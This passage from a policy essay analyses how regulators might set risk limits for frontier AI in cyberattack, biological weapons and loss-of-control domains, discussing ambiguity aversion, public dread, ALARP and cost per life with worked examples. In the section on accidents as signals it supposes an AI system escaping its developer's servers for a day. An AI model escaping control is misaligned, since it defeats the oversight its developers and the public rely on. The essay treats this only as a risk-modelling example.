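Their cyber model covers ten kinds of attack. For one of them, they assume that without AI, criminals try to hold large companies to ransom 50,000 times a year and succeed half the time, at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. An AI model as capable as Mythos Preview adds 10% more attempts, 60% of which succeed, causing another $12 billion of harm. The 60% comes from a test in which the AI model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 tries.

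Anterola and colleagues chose most of these inputs themselves, and they adjusted the ten baseline rows to add up to the $500 billion estimate of global damage. They use a 60% success rate, but their second estimate, which multiplies the chances of success at each stage of an attack, is 8.4%. They don't resolve this sevenfold difference. They also assume that AI doesn't help defenders at all. If defensive AI cancelled all the added harm from the less skilled attackers, the $68 billion total would fall to about $18 billion.

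Ambiguity could change the decision about vetted access, but probably not the one about public access. Even if global damage is only $100 billion a year, the bottom of the estimated range, public access adds about $14 billion in harm, far above the $1 billion benchmark. For access limited to vetted customers, the central estimate is $0.32 billion, but it depends on guesses about how well vetting works. If vetting let through just over three times as much harm as assumed, the model would exceed the benchmark.

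If a regulator applied maxmin to the range for global damage alone, it would take the top figure of $1 trillion and count about $136 billion of added harm instead of $68 billion. The ratio of 2 is the same as in the pathogen example, even though cyberattack is the domain with the most data.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues set out six stages, from planning an attack to evading detection, but give no probabilities for them. Multiplying six uncertain numbers compounds the uncertainty. Suppose the estimate for each stage is independently and equally likely to be half or double the true value. The overall probability could then be up to 64 times higher or lower than the central estimate. Its mean is 3.8 times the central estimate, so a regulator who squared the losses would reach a strictness ratio of about 2.5, and one who used maxmin would reach about 17. The chance that all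 six estimates are too low is only 1 in 64.

Tests of how much AI helps people plan a biological attack don't settle the matter either. In a 2024 experiment at RAND, a research institute, the attack plans of teams with a language model showed no statistically significant difference from those of teams with only the internet. In trials by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores on laboratory protocols 1.82-fold, and Claude Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97-fold, just short of a preset level of 2. The company then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues note that the samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise.

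They describe what a future floor should look like but don't set a number. Experts would estimate a range for how much AI helps at each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine the ranges. The floor would apply if attackers' chance of success at least doubled at the 90th percentile of the simulated scenarios, with the gains concentrated in the practical stages that are hardest today. Using the 90th percentile instead of the mean already builds in some aversion to ambiguity, so a regulator who adopted it shouldn't add a second penalty for ambiguity.

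For automated AI research, they avoid probabilities and measure how fast models improve. Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 on a combined index of benchmarks, about four months after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145. This is a rate of 44 points a year, 2.7 times the baseline rate of 16 and well short of their fivefold trigger. The method avoids guessing the odds of a catastrophe, but it doesn't measure expected harm, so nobody can calculate a strictness ratio for it.

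Loss of control is harder still. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that traditional risk assessment assumes engineers can identify in advance how a system will fail, which is a poor assumption for general-purpose AI. Experts dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers. A scenario they haven't thought of won't have an estimate, so maxmin won't account for it.

### Choices that don't hold up over time

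Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that ambiguity aversion is a mistake because it leads people to choices most economists would call absurd. A 2008 draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, works through several examples.

Suppose a player has bet on "black or yellow" in Ellsberg's urn. The organiser draws a ball, announces that it isn't yellow, and lets the player switch from black to red. The urn may contain no black balls, so the chance of black could be zero, while the chance of red is now at least a third. A player who follows maxmin therefore switches. But planning to switch amounts to betting on "red or yellow" from the start, which is the bet the player rejected. A player who foresees this would pay up to $33 not to hear the announcement.

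The player could instead resolve to stay with black. But suppose that players have to pay in advance for yellow to win too. A player who has paid will stay with black, and one who hasn't will choose red, although the payment can't be recovered and both face the same choice between red and black. Economics students learn early to ignore sunk costs like this.

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that these odd results come from basic trade-offs that arise naturally when the odds are unknown. That may be an adequate defense for a gambler, but regulators have to revise limits repeatedly as test results come in, and a rule that gives them a reason to avoid free safety tests has a serious defect. Regulators who average the estimates never have such a reason, since they can always ignore a result that doesn't help.

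Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why ambiguity aversion feels sensible. In daily life, the person offering a bet may have rigged it, so it is wise to avoid bets with unknown odds. People carry this habit into experiments where nobody can manipulate the odds. With AI, however, someone often can manipulate them. A developer that supplies its own risk estimates benefits from low ones, and an attacker will look for the route that the estimate missed. A regulator therefore has good reason to distrust a vague estimate from an interested party. But this reason applies to all three domains, and a regulator could ask for independent estimates instead of setting a stricter limit.

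### When the benefits are ambiguous too

Developers can also cite ambiguity to argue for a looser limit. Suppose the model that might help someone make a pathogen would also speed up vaccine research, and so prevent all deaths from a certain group of natural outbreaks. Experts think there is a 1 in 4 chance that these outbreaks would otherwise kill 120 people a year and a 3 in 4 chance that they would kill 10, for a mean of 37.5.

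Releasing the model adds 50.5 expected deaths and prevents 37.5, so a regulator who compares expected deaths would withhold it. A regulator who uses maxmin would compare the worst cases, which are 100 deaths a year if the developer releases the model and 120 if it doesn't, and would approve the release. Aversion to unknown odds doubled the strictness of the limit, but here it leads the regulator to accept the larger expected risk.

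Someone who argues for stricter limits because the probabilities of a model's harms are unknown, but ignores the same uncertainty about its benefits, is assuming that the world without the model is safe and well understood. That assumption may be reasonable for a minor product, but it needs to be justified when the claimed benefit is protection from another catastrophe.

### Paying for evidence

A regulator can often reduce ambiguity instead of penalizing it. In the earlier example of the pathogen with two equally likely probabilities, if each halving of the risk costs the developer $20 million and nobody learns more, bringing the mean down from 50.5 to 10 deaths costs about $47 million. A maxmin regulator would require a tenfold cut, costing about $66 million.

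Now suppose a study could reveal which estimate is right. Half the time, the developer would learn that the risk is only 1 death a year and spend nothing. Otherwise it would spend $66 million, so the average cost would be $33 million. Expected deaths would also fall from 10 a year to 5.5, because the safeguards would go where the risk is high. The study would be worth about $14 million to the developer, not counting the lives saved.

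For cyberattacks, the evidence Anterola and colleagues would want includes how often identity checks admit the wrong people, how often attackers get past monitoring, and how secure the model's weights are. For biological weapons, they want panels that include weapons specialists and biodefence practitioners to estimate how much AI helps at each stage. Expert estimates can't replace a record of real attacks, but they can show which stages are in dispute.

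A penalty for ambiguity can encourage developers to produce this evidence. Under maxmin, the pathogen counts as 100 deaths by default. A study that confirms the high estimate leaves the count at 100, and one that confirms the low estimate cuts it to 1. As long as the truth is one of the listed estimates, a study can't raise the count. If the regulator uses the mean, a study could raise the count from 50.5 to 100, so a developer that expects bad news has a reason not to run it. This is probably the best argument for an ambiguity penalty. It depends on who pays for the evidence, not on unknown odds being worse in themselves, and it justifies the penalty only until the evidence arrives.

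### Tightening a limit or postponing it

Developers have used uncertainty both as a reason to act and as a reason to wait. OpenAI applied the safeguards for its "High" biological weapons threshold to GPT-5 as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model met that threshold. Anthropic took a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4, but its policy at the time left the company's cyber threshold undefined because the right level was "not clear at present". The evidence that Anterola and colleagues collected makes a numerical limit easier to defend for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

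A company can know where a threshold is without knowing whether a model has passed it, or know what a model can do without knowing where to set the threshold. Precaution in the first case lowers the expected harm the company accepts, while a missing threshold in the second puts no limit on that harm, which amounts to a strictness ratio of zero. Researchers can reasonably decline to publish a number they can't support, but a regulator who waits for better evidence chooses to have no limit in the meantime. The regulator could instead set a provisional limit based on the mean of the available estimates, with a fixed date for review.

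### How far ambiguity justifies a stricter limit

Ambiguity differs between domains, so it passes the first test. Most of its effect fails the second, because the mean already gives high estimates their due weight. Only the extra aversion to unknown odds is left, and that is an attitude on which reasonable people disagree.

On the third test, the argument usually supports a stricter limit, but uncertain benefits can reverse it. A ratio of up to about 2 is defensible when the competing estimates are similarly plausible. The larger ratios in the examples, such as 17 and 50, came from maxmin and from possibilities the regulator considered unlikely. Someone who wants a limit ten times stricter on these grounds has to explain why the decision should rest on an estimate few people believe.

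The fourth test rules out tightening one limit because the odds are unknown while leaving another unset for the same reason. A developer that penalizes risks whose probabilities are unknown must do so for both biological weapons and loss of control, and must apply the same rule to the benefits it claims.

The argument is more than 60 years old, so it wasn't invented to defend a limit on AI, but the list of estimates is easy to adjust after the fact. In the pathogen example, adding one expert who puts the yearly probability at 1 in 1,000 would raise the maxmin count from 100 deaths to 1,000. A regulator should therefore name the experts, the weights and the rule before a developer tests its model.

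## Does public dread justify stricter limits?

Dread is the fear people attach to risks they see as uncontrollable, involuntary and catastrophic. It shapes what they ask of regulators more than their unease about unknown odds does. An engineered plague frightens most people far more than a wave of phishing emails, and some conclude that the plague should have a stricter limit even if both have the same expected harm.

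### How psychologists measured dread

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used economic data to estimate how much risk society accepts, assuming that people had already settled on levels they could tolerate. He estimated that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose them, as drivers do, than when someone else imposes them, as in a nuclear accident.

In *How safe is safe enough*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say what level of risk would be acceptable for each. The study also covered nine attributes of each risk, such as whether people take it voluntarily.

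Participants thought that most current risks were too high, which contradicted Starr's assumption. Current risks bore little relation to benefits, but participants would accept more risk from activities they found more useful. The nine attributes overlapped a great deal. For example, people who call a hazard voluntary usually also call it controllable and well understood. Two underlying factors captured most of the differences: dread, and how new and poorly understood the risk seemed.

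Later studies with other groups and longer lists of hazards found much the same pattern. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. The second factor, unfamiliarity, had little effect on perceived risk. Death rates didn't explain the demand for regulation. Laypeople could estimate yearly deaths reasonably well, but their judgments of risk did not closely follow those estimates. Experts' judgments did follow the death rates.

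The psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) warns that policies may fail if regulators don't understand how people think about risk. That is a good reason to study dread, but it doesn't show that a dreaded death is worse than another death. Dread ratings also can't be converted into expected deaths, so rating one hazard twice as dreadful as another doesn't imply that its limit should be twice as strict.

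An argument from public dread to stricter limits needs another premise, which could be that fear is itself a harm, that dread reveals something real about a risk, or that citizens are entitled to set priorities even when their fears are mistaken.

### Fear as a harm

Fear makes people miserable, and it changes what they do. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is more dangerous. An attack on hospital computers might similarly keep patients away from hospitals that are working normally.

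Suppose such an attack kills 100 people directly and 150 more die because they are afraid to seek treatment. The toll is 250, so the equal-harm rule lowers the permitted yearly probability from 10% to 4%. If the regulator tightened the limit again because the attack would be frightening, it would count the fear twice.

Fear can also do harm when no attack happens. If 100 million people would each pay $10 a year to stop worrying about engineered pandemics, the worry costs $1 billion a year. At the $20 million per death that SB-53's definition implies, that equals 50 deaths a year, five times the whole allowance. But a regulator can count this cost against a model only if the worry depends on how it regulates the model. Cutting the probability of a pandemic from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million would make people ten times safer but might not make them less afraid.

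If fear itself were treated as the harm, a reassuring advertising campaign would count as a safety measure, even if the product were as dangerous as before. A developer could meet a stricter limit by persuading people not to worry. So it makes sense for regulators to include the deaths and losses that fear causes, but they should be wary of treating anxiety alone as a reason for a stricter limit.

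### What dread might reveal

Public dread might be a rough guide to features of a risk that a death count leaves out. Slovic and others have long argued that laypeople think about risk more richly than experts who look only at deaths per year. To test this for AI, we can list the things people dread separately and check whether a careful estimate of expected harm already includes each one.

| What people dread | Where it already counts | Does it differ between AI domains? |
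|---|---|---|
| Many deaths at once | Severity; extra weight is catastrophe aversion | Yes |
| Harm to future generations | Severity, if the estimate covers lost future lives | Yes |
| Suffering before death | Severity, if the estimate covers illness and injury | Yes |
| A warning of worse to come | Probability, once the regulator updates it | Yes |
| Involuntary exposure | Nowhere | Hardly |
| Unfair sharing of harms and benefits | Nowhere | Somewhat |

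Estimates of expected harm can already include the features that differ most between domains. Researchers also disagree about whether the dread factor measures an emotion or mostly reflects how severe people think the consequences would be. If it mostly reflects severity, a separate penalty for dread would penalize the size of the harm twice.

The calculation does leave out whether people chose to be exposed. People who ski accept the danger in exchange for the fun, but nobody chooses to be in the path of a pandemic. This supports a stricter limit on AI risks than on skiing, although later psychologists found a much smaller gap between voluntary and involuntary risks than Starr's factor of 1,000. But it gives little reason to set different limits for different AI domains, because a patient can't opt out of a cyberattack on the nearest hospital, and people could not opt out of a world in which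 AI systems had escaped control.

The sharing of risk is similarly unfair in all three domains, because the developer collects the revenue while strangers bear much of the risk. A nerve agent would harm one city, while a pandemic would spread harm more evenly. That would make the nerve agent the more unfair of the two, but people probably dread a pandemic more.

### Accidents as signals

Psychologists call an accident's power to warn people about future accidents its signal value. They found that people judge accidents with high signal value to be more serious. Signal value tends to be high when people both dread a hazard and understand it poorly.

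The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 may not have injured anyone, yet one industry estimate put the cost of the public reaction as high as $500 billion. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why events that experts consider minor can have such large effects. They proposed that hazards interact with psychological, social and cultural processes that can strengthen or weaken the public's response.

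Some of that response may be rational. Suppose a regulator is 90% confident that the yearly chance of permanently losing control of AI is 1 in 10 billion, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100 million. With 8 billion lives at stake, expected deaths are about 9 a year, just under the allowance of 10. Then an AI system escapes its developer's servers for a day and harms nobody. If such an escape had a 50% chance of happening that year under the higher estimate and a 1% chance under the lower one, the regulator should now be about 85% sure that the higher estimate is right, which raises expected deaths to about 68 a year.

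An accident that killed nobody has therefore raised the estimated risk to almost seven times the limit. People who react with alarm are reading the evidence correctly, and an official who replies that nobody died is overlooking it. Another phishing campaign, by contrast, would teach the regulator little, because there have already been so many.

But the escape raised the estimated risk, and the allowance can stay the same. Bringing 68 expected deaths back to 10 requires about a sevenfold cut in risk. If the regulator also reduced the allowance to 1 because the escape had alarmed people, it would demand a 68-fold cut and count the escape twice, once in the estimate and once in the allowance.

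### Do people pay more to avoid dreaded deaths?

Economists have tried to measure dread in money. They start from the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $90 to lower their chance of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. If they would pay more to prevent a dreaded kind of death, the difference is a premium for dread.

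Most of this research concerns cancer, which many people fear more than a sudden accident. In *Assessing Whether There Is a Cancer Premium*, Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2014) used a large, nationally representative American survey to estimate the present value of preventing one expected cancer case ten years in the future at $10.85 million. This is consistent with a 21% premium over the median estimate for sudden deaths, which implies a value of about $9 million for preventing a sudden death. Their premium was smaller than those proposed for policy in Britain and the United States. HSE, for example, has valued preventing a cancer death at twice the ordinary figure.

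These premiums would tighten AI limits only modestly. If each death from an engineered pathogen counted as 1.21 ordinary deaths, the allowance for biological weapons would fall from 10 expected deaths a year to about 8.3. The permitted probability of a pandemic that kills 1 million people would fall from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 121,000. Counting each death as two would cut the allowance to 5, for a strictness ratio of 2.

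Even when the premium is small, dread may account for little of it. Cancer patients are often ill for months or years before they die, and people would pay to avoid the illness as well as the death. *Dread and latency impacts on a VSL for cancer risk reductions* (McDonald, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) modelled how the value of preventing a cancer death depends on the length of the illness, the delay before it begins and the cancer label itself. It found that illness before death accounted for most of the premium. If the same were true of the American figure, less than half of its 21 percentage points would be left for dread. For a pathogen or a nerve agent, a regulator could count the suffering directly.

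Two other studies try to separate factors that a simple premium combines. Alberini and Ščasný (2017), in *The Benefits of Avoiding Cancer (or Dying from Cancer)*, surveyed people aged 45 to 60 in four European countries and estimated separate values for avoiding a case of cancer and avoiding a death from it. Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2006), in *Dread risks*, tried to separate dread from a person's own chance of dying from a particular cause. Someone may pay a lot to avoid cancer because it is frightening, or because it is what is most likely to kill them. Separating the two would be even harder for AI, because few people can judge their own chance of dying in an AI catastrophe.

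Survey answers also depend on details that shouldn't matter much. Viscusi and his colleagues found a larger premium for policies that reduced cancer risk to zero. In an earlier experiment, psychologists described a vaccine to two groups of college students. One group read that it would protect half of those who took it against a disease that affects 20% of the population. The other read that it gave complete protection against one of the disease's two strains, each of which affects 10%. Either way, the vaccine cut a person's risk from 20% to 10%, but 57% of the second group said they would take it, compared with 40% of the first.

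Sunstein calls a related problem probability neglect. When a risk is frightening enough, people concentrate on the bad outcome and may pay nearly as much to remove a small chance of it as to remove a chance 20 times larger. Suppose people would pay $50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of a dreaded death, which implies a value of $5 million per death prevented. If they would also pay $50 to remove a 1 in 2 million chance, the implied value is $100 million. A regulator who took both answers at face value would conclude that the rarer risk deserves a limit 20 times stricter, even though nobody had said that the death itself was worse. This matters a lot for AI, where the probabilities can be far below 1 in 2 million.

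### Who should judge, experts or the public?

In a 1997 article on what he called "bad deaths", Sunstein accepted that a death preceded by great suffering deserves extra weight. He was more doubtful about giving extra weight to involuntariness, which is usually a matter of degree and often depends on how difficult or expensive the risk is to avoid. He would have regulators find the reason behind a fear and weigh that reason. The table above applies this approach to AI.

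In 1993, the year before he joined the US Supreme Court, Stephen Breyer described a vicious circle in which public alarm pushes Congress to pass rigid laws, regulators work from uncertain science, and the results feed more alarm. He proposed a small corps of civil servants, protected from political pressure, who would compare risks across agencies and move money to where it would save the most lives. The equal-harm rule would suit such a body well.

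*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) provides evidence for his view of public judgment. It reports studies in which people judged how often 41 causes kill Americans. Participants usually knew which causes were common and which were rare, but they thought accidents killed as many people as disease, and murder about as many as stroke. Disease actually killed about 15 times as many people as accidents, and stroke killed 11 times as many as murder.

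Experts did almost as badly in the same research. Seven internationally known engineers estimated how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed, and each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. In another experiment, participants saw a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with several major causes removed. They should have attributed about six times as many failures to "all other problems" as people who saw the full diagram, but they attributed only twice as many. Professional mechanics did almost as badly.

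That last result applies to loss of control. Experts who estimate its probability from a list of scenarios will probably put too little weight on scenarios missing from the list. Laypeople who say that experts always miss something are right about this, even if they can't say what. But an expert panel can correct for the gap by raising its estimate, so a separate dread penalty isn't needed.

In 2006 the Yale law professor Dan Kahan, with Slovic and others, objected to Sunstein's approach on different grounds. They argued that fears express people's cultural values as well as their beliefs about facts. A national survey found that people's views on hierarchy and equality, and on individualism and solidarity, helped predict how they responded to risks. On this account, someone who fears AI may partly be objecting to a few companies deciding everyone's future. An official who treats that fear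 as a miscalculation has misunderstood it, and in a democracy the person is entitled to vote on the basis of that objection.

The objection is fair, but it doesn't imply that deaths from one cause matter more than deaths from another. If people think AI companies have too much power, a legislature can break them up, tax them or supervise them. A tighter limit on biological weapons would do little to reduce that power, although a company might find it the easiest concession to offer.

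Informed citizens may also decide to accept more deaths overall in exchange for fewer deaths of a kind they dread. A legislature has the right to make that choice, but it needs to know how many more deaths to expect and be sure that voters aren't asking for extra protection against mass death that is already built into the estimate.

### Which AI risks people dread

A regulator can't use a poll of how worried people are about AI to decide which domain to treat more strictly. A useful survey would describe a pathogen, an attack on hospitals and a loss of control over AI separately. People would rate each on the attributes from the 1978 study, then choose between policies with equal expected deaths. Without such a survey, any claim about which AI risk the public dreads most is a guess based on the features of the risks.

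People probably dread biological weapons and loss of control more than cyberattacks, because the first two look uncontrollable and catastrophic. Loss of control is also new and poorly understood, while cyberattacks are familiar and mostly cause financial losses. In studies of 41 causes of death, the causes that people underestimated were usually undramatic, killed one person at a time, and were common in nonfatal forms. A cyberattack that delays treatment in dozens of hospitals fits this description. People may therefore dread such an attack too little, and if so, limits based on dread would neglect it.

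Experts have no clear ranking of these risks to compare with the public's. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to rate the severity of each risk from 1 to 5, assuming no new measures. Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks all averaged 3.49, and concentration of power averaged 3.47. The panel's estimates of the chance of catastrophe also overlapped, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks. These differences are far too small to justify unequal limits.

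Dread probably supports stricter limits in the same two domains as the arguments from mass death and unknown odds. It adds little independent support, since people dread those domains largely because so many could die and so little is known. Suppose a regulator makes the limit on biological weapons 6.3 times stricter for mass death, as the mildest slope in the earlier table does, then doubles the strictness for unknown odds and again for dread. The limit is then about 25 times stricter than the rule, and much of that comes from counting the same two facts more than once.

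### When the news changes

Public dread changes with events. Slovic and his colleagues note that purchases of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake, then decline as memories fade. They also describe a study of the causes of death that two American newspapers reported over a year. Disease killed almost 100 times as many people as murder, but the papers ran about three times as many articles about murder as about disease. People's estimates of how often each cause killed correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths the papers reported, and the correlations rose to 0.89 and 0.85 after the researchers allowed for true death rates. The newspapers may have shaped people's beliefs, or editors may have printed what readers already cared about.

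A limit that followed public dread would tighten after a widely reported cyberattack and loosen a year later, though neither change would reflect the danger. Developers need months to build safeguards, so the limit might be strictest before their safeguards were ready and loosest afterward. A regulator that wanted dread to count could measure it every few years and use the average.

The people who create a risk can also influence how much others fear it. In the 1970s, researchers working on recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genes from different organisms, warned the public that an engineered organism might escape. People praised their honesty at first. Then speculation spread, the most frightening stories got the most publicity, and some critics turned on the scientists who had raised the alarm. AI developers also publish warnings about their own products. A company that talks constantly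 about biological weapons and seldom about loss of control may lead the public to fear biological weapons more, then cite that fear to explain its limits.

### Speaking for the public

Nobody elected developers to decide how much extra weight a dreaded death deserves when they set their own limits. The people most at risk from a pandemic are not a developer's customers, and many of them live in countries where it has none. Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts, who judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks but assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues warn that this mismatch weakens the incentive to address the risks.

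A legislature has the best claim to decide whether public dread justifies stricter limits. If it has not acted, a developer could commission an independent survey, publish the questions and answers, and promise to apply the result whichever domain it favours. The sample matters, since 76 members of a civic group cannot represent a country. It may matter less for describing dread than for deciding how to respond to it, because groups that disagree about a hazard's riskiness often agree about how dreadful or controllable it seems.

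A developer that only asserts that the public is especially afraid of biological weapons has done none of this. The developer may still be right, but the public could just as easily be afraid of the autonomous agents it is about to sell.

### Dread under the five tests

Dread probably passes the first test, because people are likely to fear a pathogen or a loss of control more than most cyberattacks. It largely fails the second, because mass death, suffering and lost future lives belong in the estimate of severity, and any warning that dread provides belongs in the estimate of probability. Involuntary exposure would not be counted twice, but it hardly differs between the domains.

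On the third test, dread favours stricter limits for the risks that people fear most. The cancer studies are the best available evidence of how much stricter, and they support a strictness ratio of roughly 1.2, or 2 on the most generous reading. Even the lower figure partly reflects suffering that a regulator could count separately. Cancer is an imperfect stand-in for an engineered plague, so these numbers are weak, but nothing in the research on dread supports a ratio of 10.

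The fourth test requires a developer to respond to fear wherever the public feels it, including fear of the developer's most profitable products. The argument from dread can pass the fifth test, because research on dread is nearly fifty years old, but only if the developer measures dread before it needs the result. A legislature that knows the trade-offs may still choose a stricter limit for a dreaded risk, but a company that makes that choice for the public should be able to show that it asked the public.

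## Should limits be looser where a risk is harder to reduce?

Most of the arguments so far, including the one from dread, have been used to justify stricter limits. The usual argument for a looser limit is that the risk is hard to reduce. If a developer can remove nine-tenths of one risk cheaply but barely reduce another at any price, holding both to the same limit may waste money or stop a useful product. Safety regulators and economists take this argument seriously. It also suits developers, who often have a commercial motive to conclude that a risk is hard to reduce and who know better than anyone how hard they have tried.

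### Three things that difficulty might change

Tractability is how much a risk falls for a given cost or effort. It could influence when a limit takes effect, which safeguards a developer must then add, or how much risk the developer may leave.

When a risk is harder to reduce, developers have reason to act earlier. In the earlier biological example, the capability threshold was the point at which a model would multiply an attacker's chance of success by six. Suppose this multiple doubles every six months as models improve, and the safeguards take a year to build. The developer must then start building them when the multiple reaches 1.5. If the safeguards took only six months, the developer could wait until the multiple reached 3.

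How hard a risk is to reduce can also reasonably affect the choice of safeguards, since developers need not use the same measures in every domain. The dispute is over whether high costs should loosen the limit on residual risk or only affect how far below a fixed limit a company must go.

### One price per life

Suppose two domains each carry 100 expected deaths a year, and a regulator will pay up to $5 million to prevent one death. All the figures are invented.

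| | First domain | Second domain |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year without safeguards | 100 | 100 |
| Yearly cost of safeguards | $90 million | $500 million |
| Deaths the safeguards prevent | 90 | 50 |
| Cost per death prevented | $1 million | $10 million |
| Deaths left at $5 million per life | 10 | 100 |

The regulator requires the safeguards in the first domain but not in the second. This is efficient because the second domain's safeguards would cost $500 million and save 50 people, while the same money spent elsewhere at $5 million a life would save 100. If the equal-harm rule allows each domain 10 deaths, the second domain's strictness ratio is 0.1.

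Any price between $1 million and $10 million gives the same result. At the $20 million per person that SB-53's definition implies, the regulator would require both sets of safeguards, and 50 deaths would remain in the second domain. Without a single price, a developer could value a life at $20 million where safeguards are cheap and at $1 million where they are expensive. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends wider use of evidence-based values for preventing a death, partly to make decisions more consistent. The government expects this to increase protection in some areas and reduce it in others.

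A serious drawback of using one price per life is that it sets no upper bound on risk. If the second domain carried 10,000 expected deaths and each still cost $10 million to prevent, the regulator would prevent none of them. HSE makes this objection to decisions based purely on costs and benefits, which it contrasts with an equity-based approach that gives everyone an unconditional right to a certain level of protection.

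### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law combines the two approaches. Employers must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The key case is Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner could refuse a measure only by showing that the sacrifice was in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

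The law therefore favours safety by requiring a company to adopt a measure unless its costs are grossly larger than its benefits. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would support only measures whose benefits exceed their costs. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to prevent five workers from bruising their knees would be grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would obviously be proportionate.

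HSE has no formula for "gross", but its inspectors use rules of thumb from a 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Safeguards can be required even if they cost up to three times their benefits for risks to workers, about twice for low risks to the public, and about ten times for high ones. In the worked example, the second domain's safeguards cost $500 million, twice the $250 million value of the deaths they prevent. If the regulator treats the risk as high, the developer must adopt them because they cost less than $2.5 billion. That leaves 50 expected deaths, compared with 100 under a single price per life.

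Under this test, HSE counts lost productivity as a cost, such as when a new guard slows a machine, but ignores whether a particular company can afford the measure. If several options pass the test, the company must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper. Older plants may keep a higher residual risk than new ones, because adding equipment to an existing plant can cost more than including it in the original design. A developer could similarly argue that an existing model deserves more leeway than its next one.

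A risk can still be unacceptable after an operator has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)'s *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, issued in October 2025, separates the duty to reduce a risk from the question of whether society should tolerate it. ONR doesn't accept cost-benefit analysis as a justification for intolerable risks. If it judges the risk from an ageing facility intolerable, it expects the operator to stop unless there is no safer alternative.

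Suppose the ceiling is 10 expected deaths per domain, as under the equal-harm rule. The second domain is at 50 even with its safeguards, so the developer would have to withhold the model, or perhaps deploy it at a fifth of the scale if the risk falls in proportion. The first domain just meets the ceiling, but if another measure would prevent five more deaths for $10 million, the developer must still adopt it, which raises the domain's strictness ratio to 2. With a ceiling set this way, a risk that is hard to reduce never gets a looser limit than it would under the equal-harm rule. Domains still end up at different levels of risk, because developers have to bring the risks that are easier to reduce further below the ceiling.

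But regulators may consider difficulty when they choose the ceiling. HSE says that its limits on individual risk, a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of death for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, were "derived for activities most difficult to control". Most industries do far better. In 1999/2000, the death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) and 1 in 21,000 in construction.

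A developer could ask for a similar limit, set high enough to be met even in the AI domain where risk is hardest to reduce. This approach worked for ordinary workplaces partly because decades of records showed how many people were dying. Nobody has such records for loss of control of AI, so a limit set at whatever level developers can achieve might permit millions of expected deaths. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also accepts that society may refuse some risks because the consequences are too extreme, however unlikely they are.

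### When safeguards compete

The worked example judges each safeguard separately. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that this can give the wrong answer when the costs are large enough to make society noticeably poorer.

Suppose two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a future date unless society gives up 35% of its consumption, both now and at that date, to prevent it. Suppose also that people would give up as much as 40% to prevent either one, so each project looks worthwhile on its own. But paying for the first makes people poorer, and any further sacrifice then hurts more. They would now give up only 33% of what remains to prevent the second, which still costs 35%, so it is best to prevent one and accept the other.

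Their general rule first converts each share of consumption x into a change in welfare, (1 − x)^(1 − η) − 1. The number η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 2, the formula becomes 1/(1 − x) − 1. Applying it to the largest share people would give up to prevent a catastrophe gives the benefit B, and applying it to the share that prevention costs gives the cost K. Society should then prevent the set of catastrophes with the highest value of

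(1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of the (1 + K)s).

Martin and Pindyck summarise this by saying that benefits add but costs multiply. In one of their examples, people would give up half of their consumption to prevent the first of three catastrophes, and preventing it costs a third of consumption. They would give up three-eighths to prevent each of the other two, which cost a fifth each. The first therefore has a benefit B of 1 and a cost K of 0.5, and the others each have B = 0.6 and K = 0.25.

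| Catastrophes prevented | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| First only | 2 ÷ 1.5 | 1.33 |
| First and second | 2.6 ÷ 1.875 | 1.39 |
| All three | 3.2 ÷ 2.34 | 1.37 |
| Second and third | 2.2 ÷ 1.56 | 1.41 |

If society could prevent only one of the three, it should choose the first, but the best plan is to prevent only the other two. A government that started with the most valuable project and worked down the list would therefore choose the wrong ones to prevent.

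The result conflicts with the equal-harm rule, which would bring every domain down to the same level. Martin and Pindyck also consider projects that reduce the probability of a catastrophe without eliminating it. If removing a risk in two equal steps costs the same as removing it all at once, the best plan usually eliminates some risks, ignores others and partly reduces at most one.

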